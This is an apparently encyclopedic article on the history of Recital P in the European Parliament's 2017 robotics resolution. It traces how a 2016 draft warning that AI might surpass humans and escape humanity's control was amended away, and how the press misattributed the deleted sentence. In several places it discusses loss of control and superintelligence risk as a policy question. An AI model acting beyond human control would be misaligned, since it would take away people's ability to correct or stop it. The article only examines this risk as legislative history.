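# The superintelligence recital in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics

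## The 2017 resolution and the legal weight of its recitals

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Recital P, one of its opening clauses, reads in full: "Whereas ultimately there is a possibility that in the long-term ...". The recital does not warn that people might lose control of such an AI or that humanity might not survive it, although the resolution has a reputation for both warnings.

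The reputation probably comes from the draft of May 2016, which contained such a warning until Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee cut it. People were still quoting the longer sentence in January 2017, weeks before the final vote. Future Timeline (2017), a website about predictions, attributed it to the committee's report. *How far can we go and should we go with robots* (2017), a post on the blog of the computer security company Sophos, did the same and also misstated the warning. The drafters worried that humanity might cease to be in charge of its own destiny, but the post described a robot taking charge of its own destiny. *Policy Scan and Technology Strategy Design methodology* (2018), a paper that uses the resolution as a benchmark for AI policy, misdates it to 2016 and associates Recital P with a "disruptive effect" on society and its legal systems, a phrase that does not appear in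 the resolution.

### What Parliament adopted

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) consists of 35 recitals, 68 operative paragraphs and an annex. It mostly concerns civil liability, or who pays when a robot injures someone or breaks something. As Parliament described the existing rules, a victim could claim compensation if the harm could be traced to a particular human (a manufacturer, operator, owner or user) who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience might cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, leaving the victim with no one to sue.

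Parliament left the choice of remedy open and asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, only to study the options. The Commission was to compare strict liability, under which the victim need only prove the damage and what caused it, with a "risk management approach", which focuses on whoever was able to minimise the risk. It was also to consider compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, with a fund to cover uninsured damage. Another option was electronic personhood, a legal status that the most sophisticated robots might have "in the long run" and that would make them responsible for the damage they cause.

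The rest of the resolution covers driverless cars, drones, surgical robots, care of the elderly, jobs, and a possible EU agency for robotics. The annex contains a Charter on Robotics, which consists of a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. Under the licences, designers should build in kill switches and users may not turn a robot into a weapon.

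The resolution deals with insurance, but its opening recital, Recital A, refers to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The European Parliament's list of committee amendments shows that one member, Eleftherios Synadinos, proposed deleting the recital, but it stayed in. Later in the text, Parliament says that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics must apply to designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert them into machine code. A footnote reproduces the laws, including the one Asimov numbered zero, that a robot may not harm humanity. Nothing else in the adopted text comes as close to mentioning a danger to humanity as a whole.

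The resolution and its annex contain very little of the vocabulary of the debate over advanced AI. "Surpass" occurs once, in Recital P. "Superintelligence", "general intelligence", "existential", "loss of control" and "survival" do not occur. "Long-term" occurs four times: in Recital P, in a recital on the social effects of autonomous machines, in a request for research into long-term risks and opportunities, and in a request to monitor job trends.

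Parliament's own staff did not treat Recital P as news either. The press release on the vote, which appears in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), covers liability, driverless cars, jobs, ethics and the proposed agency. In it, the rapporteur (the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee), Luxembourg Social Democrat Mady Delvaux, complained that a "right-wing coalition" had refused to consider possible job losses, but she did not mention machines outthinking people. *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a short summary for Parliament's research service, also omits the subject.

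### A request the Commission could refuse

The resolution is not a law, and Parliament could not have made it one by itself. The Commission drafts almost all EU legislation. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then amend the Commission's proposal and vote on it. Members of the European Parliament generally cannot table bills, unlike members of most national parliaments. *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, a European Parliament press release from a later campaign to change this, says the right of initiative belongs "almost entirely" to the Commission.

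Parliament used an indirect route to legislation in the 2017 resolution. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) allows it to request "any appropriate proposal" from the Commission on a matter where it thinks the EU needs to act. The Commission may decline, but it must give Parliament its reasons. The article sets no deadline and no standard for those reasons.

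Such a request needs a majority of Parliament's "component Members", meaning more than half of all seats, not just of votes cast. Parliament then had 751 seats, so the threshold was 376. Parliament's records give different results for the vote, but both exceed this threshold. The press release gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, while the summary in its legislative database, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451, 138 and 20.

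Parliament requested a directive on civil law rules for robotics (a directive is an EU law that each member state carries out through its own legislation). It asked the Commission to look ahead to legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years". But Recital P is about what might happen "ultimately" and "in the long-term". Parliament never put a date on those words, so we can't be certain that they refer to a time beyond the 15 years, but that is the natural reading. Another recital supports it, because there Parliament judged it appropriate to start with civil liability "in view of the stage reached" in robotics and AI.

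Parliament had little reason to expect the Commission to comply quickly. It later complained that, until 2019, the Commission had not followed up most of the legislative initiative reports Parliament had adopted since 2011 with appropriate proposals.

### What a recital can do

A recital gives reasons for a text, while an operative paragraph states a position or makes a request. In paragraph 7, for example, Parliament asks the Commission and the member states to promote studies of the long-term "risks and opportunities" of robots and AI, and anyone could check a few years later whether they had done so. Recital P, which raises the possibility that AI might surpass people, is addressed to no one. The Commission could have granted every request in the resolution, or refused every one with full reasons, without mentioning that possibility.

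The resolution does not state that Recital P is the reason for paragraph 7. Parliament may well have intended that link, since the possibility that machines may one day surpass human intelligence is a reason to fund research on long-term risk. But the recital on the social effects of autonomous machines would support paragraph 7 equally well, and removing Recital P would not change what Parliament requests there.

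Neither clause is binding. Governments are free to ignore the request in paragraph 7, and the Commission can refuse the formal request for a directive as long as it explains why. This is the main difference between a resolution and a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state. A regulation also has recitals, but they precede articles that people must obey and courts must interpret.

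Under the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for drafting EU legal acts, recitals give "concise reasons for the chief provisions" and may not contain "normative provisions or political exhortations". Drafters should normally leave out any recital that does not help to justify the articles. The guide applies to legislation, so Parliament broke no rule in 2017. Recital P would still have been difficult to justify under the guide, because it is hard to name a provision in the resolution that depends on it.

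In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that the preamble to a law, where its recitals appear, "has no binding legal force" and cannot be used to avoid what the articles provide. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the unauthorised insemination of cattle with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed whose extreme muscling often makes calving difficult. An EU directive stopped member states from prohibiting semen from bulls that another member state had accepted after the proper tests, and Belgium had accepted these. But a recital in the directive said that breeders must avoid "any impairment of the pedigree" and that bulls must be free of hereditary defects. The court ruled that Sweden could not rely on this recital to keep the semen out.

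Courts can still use recitals to interpret a law. In a case reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, about what counts as residue from the extraction of maize germ oil, the Court of Justice began with the literal terms of the regulation's first article. It then used the preamble to establish the regulation's purpose, because a provision's context and objects matter as well as its wording. So a recital cannot override a clear article, but it can help to settle what an unclear one means, which may decide whether a company or a regulator wins a case.

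Recital P cannot guide a judge's interpretation of the law, because the resolution has no articles to interpret. Its sentence about AI surpassing human intellect would carry more legal weight in the preamble of a regulation. The recital does have some political weight, because a majority of an elected parliament acknowledged the possibility and anyone arguing with the Commission could quote it. But that weight is probably small, since the sentence is so vague.

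### Surpass whom, and at what?

Three terms from the debate over advanced AI help to show how vague the recital is. Artificial general intelligence usually means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all such tasks. Some writers set a higher bar. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems might become persons in law, requires machines to exceed humans "across every domain". While these two terms describe what a machine can do, loss of control describes a situation in which the people who are supposed to be in charge of an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it.

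Each of these definitions tells the reader what to look for, even though terms such as "nearly all" and "roughly" are imprecise. Recital P is less clear, because "human intellectual capacity" might mean that of an average adult, of the best specialist in each field, or of humanity working together, which are very different standards. Parliament also did not specify how many tasks the AI must be better at, or by what margin. On the loosest reading, this had already happened when the members voted, since a chess computer had beaten the world champion twenty years before, while on the strictest, Recital P describes something beyond most definitions of superintelligence. The sixteen-word clause also contains four hedges, "ultimately", "possibility", "in the long-term" and "could", which together make it nearly impossible to disagree with.

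The gap between Recital P and loss of control is wider, because AI surpassing people doesn't imply that they lose control of it, or the reverse. An AI might surpass people at everything and still do as they ask and stop when told. People might also lose control of a system that isn't very intelligent, such as a computer worm that is hard to stop because it copies itself from machine to machine. Recital P contains none of the argument needed to get from "AI could surpass us" to "we might lose control of it", which would have to address what very capable systems would do and whether anyone could correct them.

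Parliament did write about control elsewhere in the resolution. In paragraph 3 it called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Unlike Recital P, this paragraph is operative, but the rest of it is about robots complementing human abilities instead of replacing them, and about the emotional attachments that children and elderly people may form to them. The engineers' code in the annex is similarly practical. It treats reversibility, the ability to undo a robot's last action or series of actions, as a condition of controlling the robot. These demands are sensible for a care robot or a surgical arm, but Parliament never asked whether people could still meet them with a machine that had surpassed human intellectual capacity. The draft of May 2016 had connected such machines with the problem of control.

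## The 2016 draft: the warning and its authors

Draft Recital I made that connection in a single sentence. Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur, put it before the Legal Affairs Committee in her draft report of 31 May 2016. It gets from the abilities of AI to the survival of humanity in four steps, which look like this in the European Parliament's published text:

| Step | Words of the recital | Hedges |
|---|---|---|
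| AI surpasses people | "within the space of a few decades AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" | "ultimately", "a possibility", "could" |
| People are not ready for it | "in a manner which, if not prepared for" | "if" |
| Control becomes difficult | "could pose a challenge to humanity's capacity to control its own creation" | "could", "challenge" |
| Humanity's future is in doubt | "in charge of its own destiny"; "the survival of the species" | "perhaps" |

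The drafters warned only of AI that surpasses people in a particular "manner" and for which people have not prepared. Even then, they described the result as a "challenge" to human control, which people might meet, and not as an actual loss of control. The word "consequently" links this challenge to the threat to humanity's survival, so survival is in doubt only because control is. The recital leaves out other ways in which AI might endanger humanity, such as people using it to design weapons.

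If a reader gives each of the four hedged steps an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is one in sixteen, or about 6%. The drafters gave no odds, and these are only an illustration, but with odds like these someone could endorse Recital I while thinking that humanity would very probably be fine.

The warning is bolder about timing. Although "ultimately" suggests a distant future, "a few decades" from 2016 is within the lifetime of many people alive then. Delvaux seems to have reconsidered the timing. The European Parliament's list of committee amendments shows that she proposed "in a long-term perspective" instead and kept the rest of the warning word for word.

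### What surrounded the warning

In Delvaux's draft, Recital I is the last of five consecutive recitals about possible harms. The others concern lost jobs and inequality, faulty or hacked robots, personal data, and the dignity of people who receive care from machines. Recital D, just before these five, describes the benefits, which are efficiency, savings and fewer people doing dangerous work in the short to medium term, and the prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. That prospect is about as speculative as the warning in Recital I but has fewer hedges. The two recitals look like a pair, with the best long-term outcome at the start of the list and the worst at the end.

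Recital L is the draft's version of the clause on Asimov's laws, and it applies them to people only "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". This implies that self-aware robots might have to obey the laws themselves. But a machine might outthink people without being self-aware, so Recital L does not support the warning in Recital I. It does show that the drafters were willing to speculate about machine self-awareness as well as intelligence. In another recital they asked whether the law should regard robots as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or create a new category for them.

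The draft's warning includes the phrase "if not prepared for", but the draft proposes very few preparations. In paragraph 25, Delvaux called on the Commission to update the law once it becomes possible to build robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. This request comes closest to addressing the machines of Recital I, but it amounts to waiting for them to arrive. In paragraph 4, on research into the "real risks and opportunities" of robotics, she asked for a mechanism for "short-term verification" of the results. Only the adopted resolution, which omitted the warning, asked for studies of long-term risks.

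Her proposed EU agency for robotics might have helped, because it would have monitored the technology and reported to Parliament every year. But the draft describes the agency's purpose as giving technical, ethical and regulatory advice on robotics in general. Another recital recommends a "gradualist, pragmatic cautious approach" in the manner of Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, starting with civil liability. That approach is reasonable for insurance law but less obviously suited to preparing for something that might threaten the human species.

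The draft ends with an explanatory statement of about three pages. It covers risks that also appear elsewhere in the draft: safety, privacy, integrity, dignity, autonomy, liability, jobs, and the attachment that vulnerable people may form to care robots. It does not mention superintelligence under any name, or human survival, so a committee member who read only this statement would not have known that the warning existed. In the whole draft, "surpass" and "survival" occur only in Recital I, and "superintelligence", "general intelligence", "existential" and "loss of control" do not occur.

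### How the report came about

The report started as a project about regulating ordinary robots. Delvaux entered the European Parliament in 2014, after a career as a teacher and then as a Luxembourg minister responsible at various times for social security, transport, telecommunications and education. She had studied Latin, Greek and French literature. "I didn't know anything about robots, and I don't like science fiction," she told the robotics news site Robohub in an interview titled *The Robot Economy* (2016).

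In autumn 2014 she learned at a workshop about RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project to produce guidelines for regulating robots. After the workshop, she lobbied her colleagues on the Legal Affairs Committee to set up a working group. In *A European perspective on robot law*, an interview by Weng (2016), she said that RoboLaw's results had "laid the cornerstone of our work" and that it would have been a shame not to react to them.

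The Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, an Italian university, gives some of the credit for the new group to one of its own researchers, Bertolini, who works on liability for robots. In *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), the school says that the committee heard him in September 2014 and that this "triggered an intense political debate" that led to the group. The school was advertising his next appearance, so it had a reason to overstate his role. Its account is compatible with Delvaux's, and the two may refer to the same event.

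The committee set up the working group on 20 January 2015, and Delvaux chaired it. The group included members of the Legal Affairs Committee and of the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. Its main task was to draft civil law rules for robotics and AI.

Delvaux listed her priorities in an interview that EuropaWire (2015) published that April: European standards, clear liability, protection against hacking, more testing of how robots behave around people, and prices that everyone could afford. She also feared that robots from outside Europe would "invade" the market if the EU had no legal framework. Asked what kinds of robots the group would cover, she included vacuum cleaners, intelligent fridges, drones, surgical robots and AI, and added, "Androids are our last concern". However, she said the group knew where it would start but not where it would end.

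It is hard to reconstruct what the group discussed over the next year. Delvaux told Robohub that it met monthly and invited experts. But the group's official page, the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, lists only three meetings, all in 2016, and names no experts. Only one of those meetings, on 3 March, took place before the draft.

The committee also held a hearing on 21 April 2016, about six weeks before the date on the draft. Post & Parcel's *European Parliament legal committee focuses on "rise of the robots"* reports that legal and robotics engineering experts spoke there. The committee's chair, the Czech member Pavel Svoboda, talked about the moral implications of new technology and said "values should be spread", according to FinChannel, a financial news site. Bertolini was due to present his work on liability and risk management at a public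 committee hearing that spring, presumably this one.

The Legal Affairs Committee also asked STOA, Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology, for a study of cyber-physical systems, meaning networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. *How will robots change our lives?* (Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the study's three phases. Experts first described technical trends in seven fields. *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016) covers one of them. Technical experts and social scientists then looked for possible future concerns and developed scenarios. In the last phase, "legal backcasting", the team worked backwards from those concerns to the laws that might need to change.

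The study looked ahead to 2050, 34 years after the draft, which fits "a few decades" rather well. It could also have reached the drafters in time. It was meant to give evidence to the working group, whose debates fed into the draft, and Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* (2016) dates a scenario workshop to 18 February 2016, more than three months before the draft.

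But the resemblance is probably limited to the dates. The conclusions that van Woensel and colleagues summarise are about accountability, liability, data ownership, privacy and the safety of people who work near robots, not about machines that surpass people. They presented the study a month after the draft and recommended it to other committees as a tool for preparing opinions on Delvaux's text. The draft does not cite the study, but the adopted resolution does. So STOA informed the later stages of the report and may have informed the draft through the working group, but there is no sign that it contributed the warning.

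### Who wrote the sentence?

Delvaux's name is on the cover of the draft, and people writing at the time treated it as her work. A Parliament news item from April 2016, which EU Reporter carried, described the draft as "being written by Mady Delvaux", and van Woensel and colleagues also called her its writer. The Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that she had written the annexed Charter on Robotics herself, but it could not reach her for comment and may have inferred this from the draft.

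These attributions don't establish who wrote the warning, because people normally refer to a parliamentary report by its rapporteur's name, and rapporteurs have help from their assistants, advisers in their political group and the committee's secretariat. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislative procedures, lists Delvaux as rapporteur and five shadow rapporteurs, who followed the report for other political groups, but it does not record who drafted which clause.

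An outside expert could also have supplied the sentence. The explanatory statement credits experts "from very diverse backgrounds" with important contributions "which are included in this resolution", but does not identify the experts or their contributions.

Delvaux did not mention AI surpassing people when she spoke to Weng in July 2016 or to Robohub in October, both after the draft had come out. She told Weng that electronic personhood could wait for "a second step", because self-driving cars and drones were more pressing. She told Robohub about the danger that people might confuse androids with humans, and said that she believed in keeping a "human in the loop". Neither interviewer asked her about Recital I, so her silence is weak evidence about what she believed, but it suggests that the warning was not among the points she most wanted to make about the report.

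She stood by the recital. When she amended it, she changed only the timing, and she would hardly have kept the references to destiny and survival if someone had added them without her agreement. She is therefore responsible for the sentence, though she may not have written it. The reference to Pygmalion at the start of the draft would suit someone who had studied classical literature, but Recital I contains no similar clue to who wrote it.

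The warning's author is unknown. My guess is that an assistant or adviser wrote it for Delvaux's approval, because much parliamentary drafting is done that way, but no document or interview confirms this.

### Where the idea may have come from

RoboLaw is the only influence on the report that Delvaux confirmed, and she did not connect it with Recital I. The evidence for what influenced the warning itself consists of its similarities to what others had recently said or written.

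The Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines for AI that covers long-term risks, cannot have been the source of the warning. AI researchers and others drew them up at a conference in California in January 2017, only weeks before Parliament adopted its resolution, but the draft with the warning was already seven months old.

The physicist Stephen Hawking is a better candidate. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Dowe (2014) reported for the World Economic Forum that Hawking was concerned machines might surpass people, and that he expected AI to "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". The interview attracted a lot of attention the month before the committee set up its working group. Like Recital I, it raised the possibility that AI could surpass people and threaten their survival, but the recital omits Hawking's most distinctive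 claim, that AI would improve itself. Hawking's name appears in the European Parliament's amendments, where the Greek member Notis Marias proposed a new recital about scholars who objected to the development of AI. Marias was responding to the draft, so his amendment is not evidence of what the drafters had read.

The argument in Recital I follows an order closer to that of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might be impossible to control, that humanity's fate could then depend on what the machine did, and that people should therefore work out how to control it before they build it. Recital I also moves from intelligence to control to survival, and it includes the condition about preparing. However, the draft does not cite the book or use the word "superintelligence". By 2016 the argument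 had also spread far beyond Bostrom's readers, so a drafter could have picked it up from a newspaper.

The best textual evidence concerns a different recital. On 11 January 2015, nine days before the committee created its working group, AI scientists and others published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reports that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, and mentions both Hawking and Bostrom.

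The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The summary of the longer document attached to it, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), uses nearly the same words. Draft Recital N in Delvaux's text expresses the hope that the benefits of robotics and AI will be broadly shared, "while as far as possible avoiding potential pitfalls". Only three consecutive words match, and "potential pitfalls" is a stock phrase, but borrowing is plausible because both texts pair the phrase with the benefits of AI.

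The committee's staff certainly knew of the letter later that year. The European Parliament's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a draft programme for a workshop with national parliaments on 17 October, identifies two of the speakers, the computer scientists Francesca Rossi and Murray Shanahan, as signatories. Their session was titled "Will artificial intelligence bring in utopia or destruction?", which is roughly the contrast between Recital D and Recital I. A keynote on AI as a threat to human development still had no confirmed speaker. But the workshop came more than four months after the draft report, so the staff may have learned of the letter in between.

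Even if the drafters consulted the letter in May, it would not be enough to explain the warning, because it does not mention AI surpassing people or the survival of humanity. The closest it comes to Recital I is the statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which almost nobody on the committee would have wanted to delete.

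## How the warning was cut in committee

Members of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed more than 350 amendments to Delvaux's draft. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October, contains the first 132, six of which concern draft Recital I and its warning. None of the six contains the whole sentence that the committee eventually adopted, but its parts appear among them.

### The six amendments

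Amendment 60 would have deleted the whole recital. Three Liberals proposed it: Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg of the Netherlands, and Kaja Kallas of Estonia, later the EU's foreign policy chief. They also wanted to delete the recital about Frankenstein's monster, and to replace the one about humankind standing on the threshold of a new industrial revolution with a drier text about costs, fundamental rights and the rule of law. They seem to have preferred to address AI risks that people could already observe. They proposed a recital on discrimination, due process and transparency in machine learning, and the committee accepted it word for word.

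Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed amendment 61, which would have cut everything about control, destiny and survival but kept the forecast that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". The English version of his text ends with the stray words "in a manner", probably a translation error, since Voss wrote in German.

Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian nationalist and the shadow rapporteur on the report for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), proposed Amendment 62. He kept the warning but changed its condition from "if not prepared for" to "if not closely monitored". This condition is weaker, since people can monitor a technology closely without planning what to do if it goes wrong. He also moved the challenge to human control to "some future point". Under his wording, AI might surpass people within a few decades and become hard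 to control only later.

In amendment 63 Notis Marias, a Greek member of the same group, proposed that the recital describe AI as surpassing human intellectual capacity only "to some degree". This made the forecast more modest, but he left the rest of the warning in place, so a reader could conclude that even a slightly superior AI might threaten human control. He probably wasn't trying to play down the danger, since he also wanted Parliament to cite Hawking's objections to AI.

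Delvaux's amendment 64 replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective". Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that it was one of 19 amendments she tabled to her own draft. Another deleted the promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity", so she toned down the draft's most optimistic sentence as well as its most pessimistic one.

Max Andersson, a Swedish Green and also a shadow rapporteur, left Recital I alone and proposed a new recital to follow it. Amendment 65 calls for safeguards and "the possibility of human control and verification" when businesses, public authorities or courts rely on automated decision-making. The committee accepted it unchanged, and in the final resolution it comes directly after Recital P, from which the committee had removed the draft's passage on whether humanity could control something more intelligent than itself. Andersson's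 recital returns to the subject of control, but addresses the much narrower question of whether an official can check a computer's recommendation.

A Social Democrat and two members of the right-wing ECR wanted to keep the warning in Recital I, while three Liberals and a Christian Democrat wanted to remove it, so the disagreement did not follow the usual division between left and right.

### Where the adopted sentence came from

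Only Voss proposed to stop the sentence after the forecast, and only Delvaux proposed to change the date. The adopted text does both.

| Version | When AI could surpass people | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Recital I, May 2016 | "within the space of a few decades" | The warning about control and survival |
| Voss, amendment 61 | "within the space of a few decades" | "in a manner", then nothing |
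| Delvaux, amendment 64 | "in a long-term perspective" | The warning about control and survival |
| Adopted text, 2017 | "in the long-term" | Nothing |

The committee's text is weaker than what either Voss or Delvaux had asked for. It omits both the date that Voss would have kept and the reference to danger that Delvaux would have kept.

The committee most likely combined the two amendments through a compromise amendment, but this is an inference. In the European Parliament, a rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs usually meet once the amendments are in and merge rival proposals into compromise amendments, on which the committee then votes. However, Parltrack lists no compromise text among the documents for this procedure. The committee might instead have voted on Delvaux's amendment in two parts, accepting the forecast and rejecting the warning, after which someone tidied the wording.

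The adopted sentence has "in the long-term," with a superfluous hyphen and a comma after it. Dzhambazki had begun amendment 22, which became Recital G, with the same phrase and punctuation. This is a small clue that the phrase may have come from him, since as a shadow rapporteur he would have taken part in any negotiation. A copy editor could also have made the two recitals match. If there was a compromise, Delvaux probably agreed to it, because rapporteurs normally lead these talks.

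### Why the committee might have cut it

Members may attach a written justification to an amendment, but none of these six has one. Any explanation of why the committee cut the warning therefore has to rely on the other changes it made at the same time.

The committee removed several other speculative passages. It deleted "virtually unbounded prosperity", as Delvaux, Marias and Dzhambazki had all proposed. It also deleted the draft's reference to robots that might become self-aware, after two members of the European People's Party (EPP), Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni, proposed a version about robots with "built-in autonomy" and the ability to learn. Dzhambazki's amendment 22 described machines with the capacity "to think and make decisions independently", and the committee replaced "to think" with "to be trained".

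These changes suggest that a majority wanted a more practical report, with less about what machines might become. The committee also cut the hopeful prediction at the other end of the draft's list, which makes it less likely that members objected to the warning in particular. But it was inconsistent, because it kept Frankenstein's monster, the new industrial revolution and electronic personhood, the last of which is at least as speculative as anything it deleted. It also kept the possibility that AI might surpass people, which the three Liberals had wanted to remove along with the rest.

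The committee may also have cut the warning for fear of discouraging innovation. It added a reference to not "stifling innovation" to the recital on the new industrial revolution, and another recital now stated that any rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development". The EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement from the day of the plenary vote, called for civil law rules to be adapted "to boost innovation and creativity". In the plenary debate, Boni told members that "this is not the time for strong regulation" (European Parliament, 2017). A sentence about the survival of the species would have fit poorly with that position, since it is an obvious argument for strong regulation. But neither the statement nor Boni's remark concerned the warning, and both came after the committee had removed it.

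A compromise may explain the outcome better than either motive. Some members wanted no recital and others wanted to keep nearly all of it, and the adopted sentence falls between the two. It still mentions that AI might surpass people but no longer includes a reason to worry about it.

### The votes of January and February 2017

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence*. The vote was 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The committee's text came out on 27 January as Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), with the shortened sentence as Recital Q. In its summary of the report, the European Parliament highlighted the demand for human control over machines but did not mention Recital Q.

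The plenary adopted the sentence word for word, but Recital Q became Recital P. The adopted resolution omits the committee's Recital K, which had raised the idea of taxing the work done by robots, so the recitals after it moved up one place.

The minutes of the session, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017) in the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal, list 28 recorded votes on the report, meaning votes for which Parliament publishes how each member voted. Eleven were on recitals, but none was on Recital Q. Parltrack lists the same recorded votes. Parliament may still have voted on the recital separately by show of hands, as it does for many votes, but any such vote left the text unchanged.

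Members read the text closely enough that someone requested a separate vote on the single word "definitely" in Recital M, on robots in the workplace. Four of the recorded votes concerned ethical principles for robotics researchers, including the principle that robots should not harm people. The possibility that AI might surpass human intellect was apparently less contentious than either.

Parliament published two totals for the final vote, 396 to 123 in its press release and 451 to 138 in its legislative database, and the difference is still unexplained. Agence Europe's news report on the vote, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, gives the press release's figures. Parltrack gives the database's figures, but in the same words as the database's summary, so it isn't independent confirmation.

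Members can correct their votes afterwards, but corrections are unlikely to explain the difference. They would have had to reduce the abstentions from 85 to 20, and only five members corrected their votes in the first recorded vote of that day. The total of 396 to 123 is therefore probably right, and the database summary probably contains an error, perhaps a figure from another vote.

Delvaux was unhappy with the result, apparently because of the dispute over work and welfare rather than the cut to the warning. Agence Europe described her as "much embittered" by the amendments to her text and quoted a tweet in which she blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate. The Liberals and the EPP had asked for a separate vote on a passage about a basic income, and the plenary rejected the idea. In Parliament's press release, she expressed no regret about losing the sentence on human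 survival.

### What remained about control

The strongest surviving statement is paragraph 3, which calls for human control "at all times". It was not in Delvaux's draft and first appeared in the committee's report of January 2017, which no longer contained the warning.

Its author is uncertain. It does not appear among Delvaux's 19 amendments. Its three subjects (robots that complement people, human control, and emotional attachment to machines) are largely unrelated, which suggests that somebody combined several proposals. The part about complementing people resembles amendment 36, in which the Italian shadow rapporteur Laura Ferrara and nine colleagues asked that robots mainly support human abilities instead of replacing people completely.

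The demand for control probably came from one of the six other committees that gave opinions on the report. The next two paragraphs of the resolution, on the internal market and on small businesses, clearly did, because Parltrack's record of amendments to one of the draft opinions contains nearly the same words. Paragraph 3 may have come from the civil liberties committee. Boni, who wrote its opinion, spoke in the plenary debate about preventing emotional dependency on robots, which is the paragraph's third subject. This is thin evidence, since Delvaux had often expressed the same worry.

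In the plenary, members held a recorded vote on whether paragraph 3 should say that robot technology should focus on complementing human capabilities "and not on replacing them", and they kept those words. The minutes show no similar request for a separate vote on the paragraph's words about control.

Paragraph 3 stayed in the resolution and is in one respect more demanding than the deleted warning. Recital I said that humanity might find it difficult to control its own creation. Paragraph 3 calls for a guarantee of human control at all times, with no exception for very capable machines.

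The committee cut the recital's warning but added to paragraph 7 a reference to long-term risks and a request for a public dialogue on the consequences of the technology "as soon as possible". These additions may have been part of the same bargain as the cut, or just someone else's amendment.

The paragraph also cites the precautionary principle, which lets public authorities act against a possible danger before scientists are certain of it. Parliament applied the principle to the safety checks that robots should pass between the laboratory and the market, although it would also have suited the warning well, which concerned a less immediate danger.

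The annex has the most concrete provisions, on reversible actions and kill switches. They set out specific steps for engineers and designers to take, which neither Recital P nor the deleted warning did.

### The deleted sentence in the press

The first journalists to quote the warning identified its source correctly. Three weeks after the date on Delvaux's draft, CNN (2016) attributed it to "a draft report". But CNN shortened the sentence, leaving out "perhaps" and other words, which made the danger to human survival seem as likely as the difficulty of control.

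The mistaken attributions began right after the committee vote. The committee approved its report on 12 January 2017 but did not publish it until 27 January, and until then the May draft was probably the only full version most people could find. Sophos misattributed the deleted sentence on 13 January. Future Timeline's *EU considers “electronic personhood” for robots* (2017) made the same mistake on 24 January, though it also reported the result of the committee vote. The draft and the final report are easy to confuse because they have the same title, procedure number and rapporteur.

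Other coverage made the committee sound more worried about superintelligence than it was. The International Business Times opened its story on the vote with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and his call for rules to keep machines under human control, and commented that European lawmakers seemed to be listening. But the committee had just approved a text without the passage closest to Bostrom's argument.

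Delvaux may have encouraged this impression. The day after the committee vote, TheJournal.ie reported that she had told the news site EurActiv that without rules humanity could face "the apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters". This is more dramatic than anything in her draft, and her 2016 interviews had left superintelligence out. She may have taken the danger more seriously than those interviews suggest, or she may have found that apocalyptic language got journalists' attention. People who read her remark alongside the news of the vote had little reason to suspect that the committee had dropped the warning.

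The sentence changed further as it spread. *MEPs Discuss Need For 'Kill Switch' In Robots And AI*, an item from the Irish radio station 98FM, replaced the "few decades" with "a matter of years" and gave the threat to the survival of the species as the reason for setting up a European robotics agency, a connection Delvaux's draft had not made.

The confusion continued after the final text was published, because copies of the draft remained online. A Queen Mary University of London website has one, with the full warning, under a title that presents it as a report by the European Parliament (2017). The title includes "Electronic personhood" but not "draft", so a student looking for Parliament's position could easily quote the warning in good faith.

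## The argument behind the warning and the experts who disputed it

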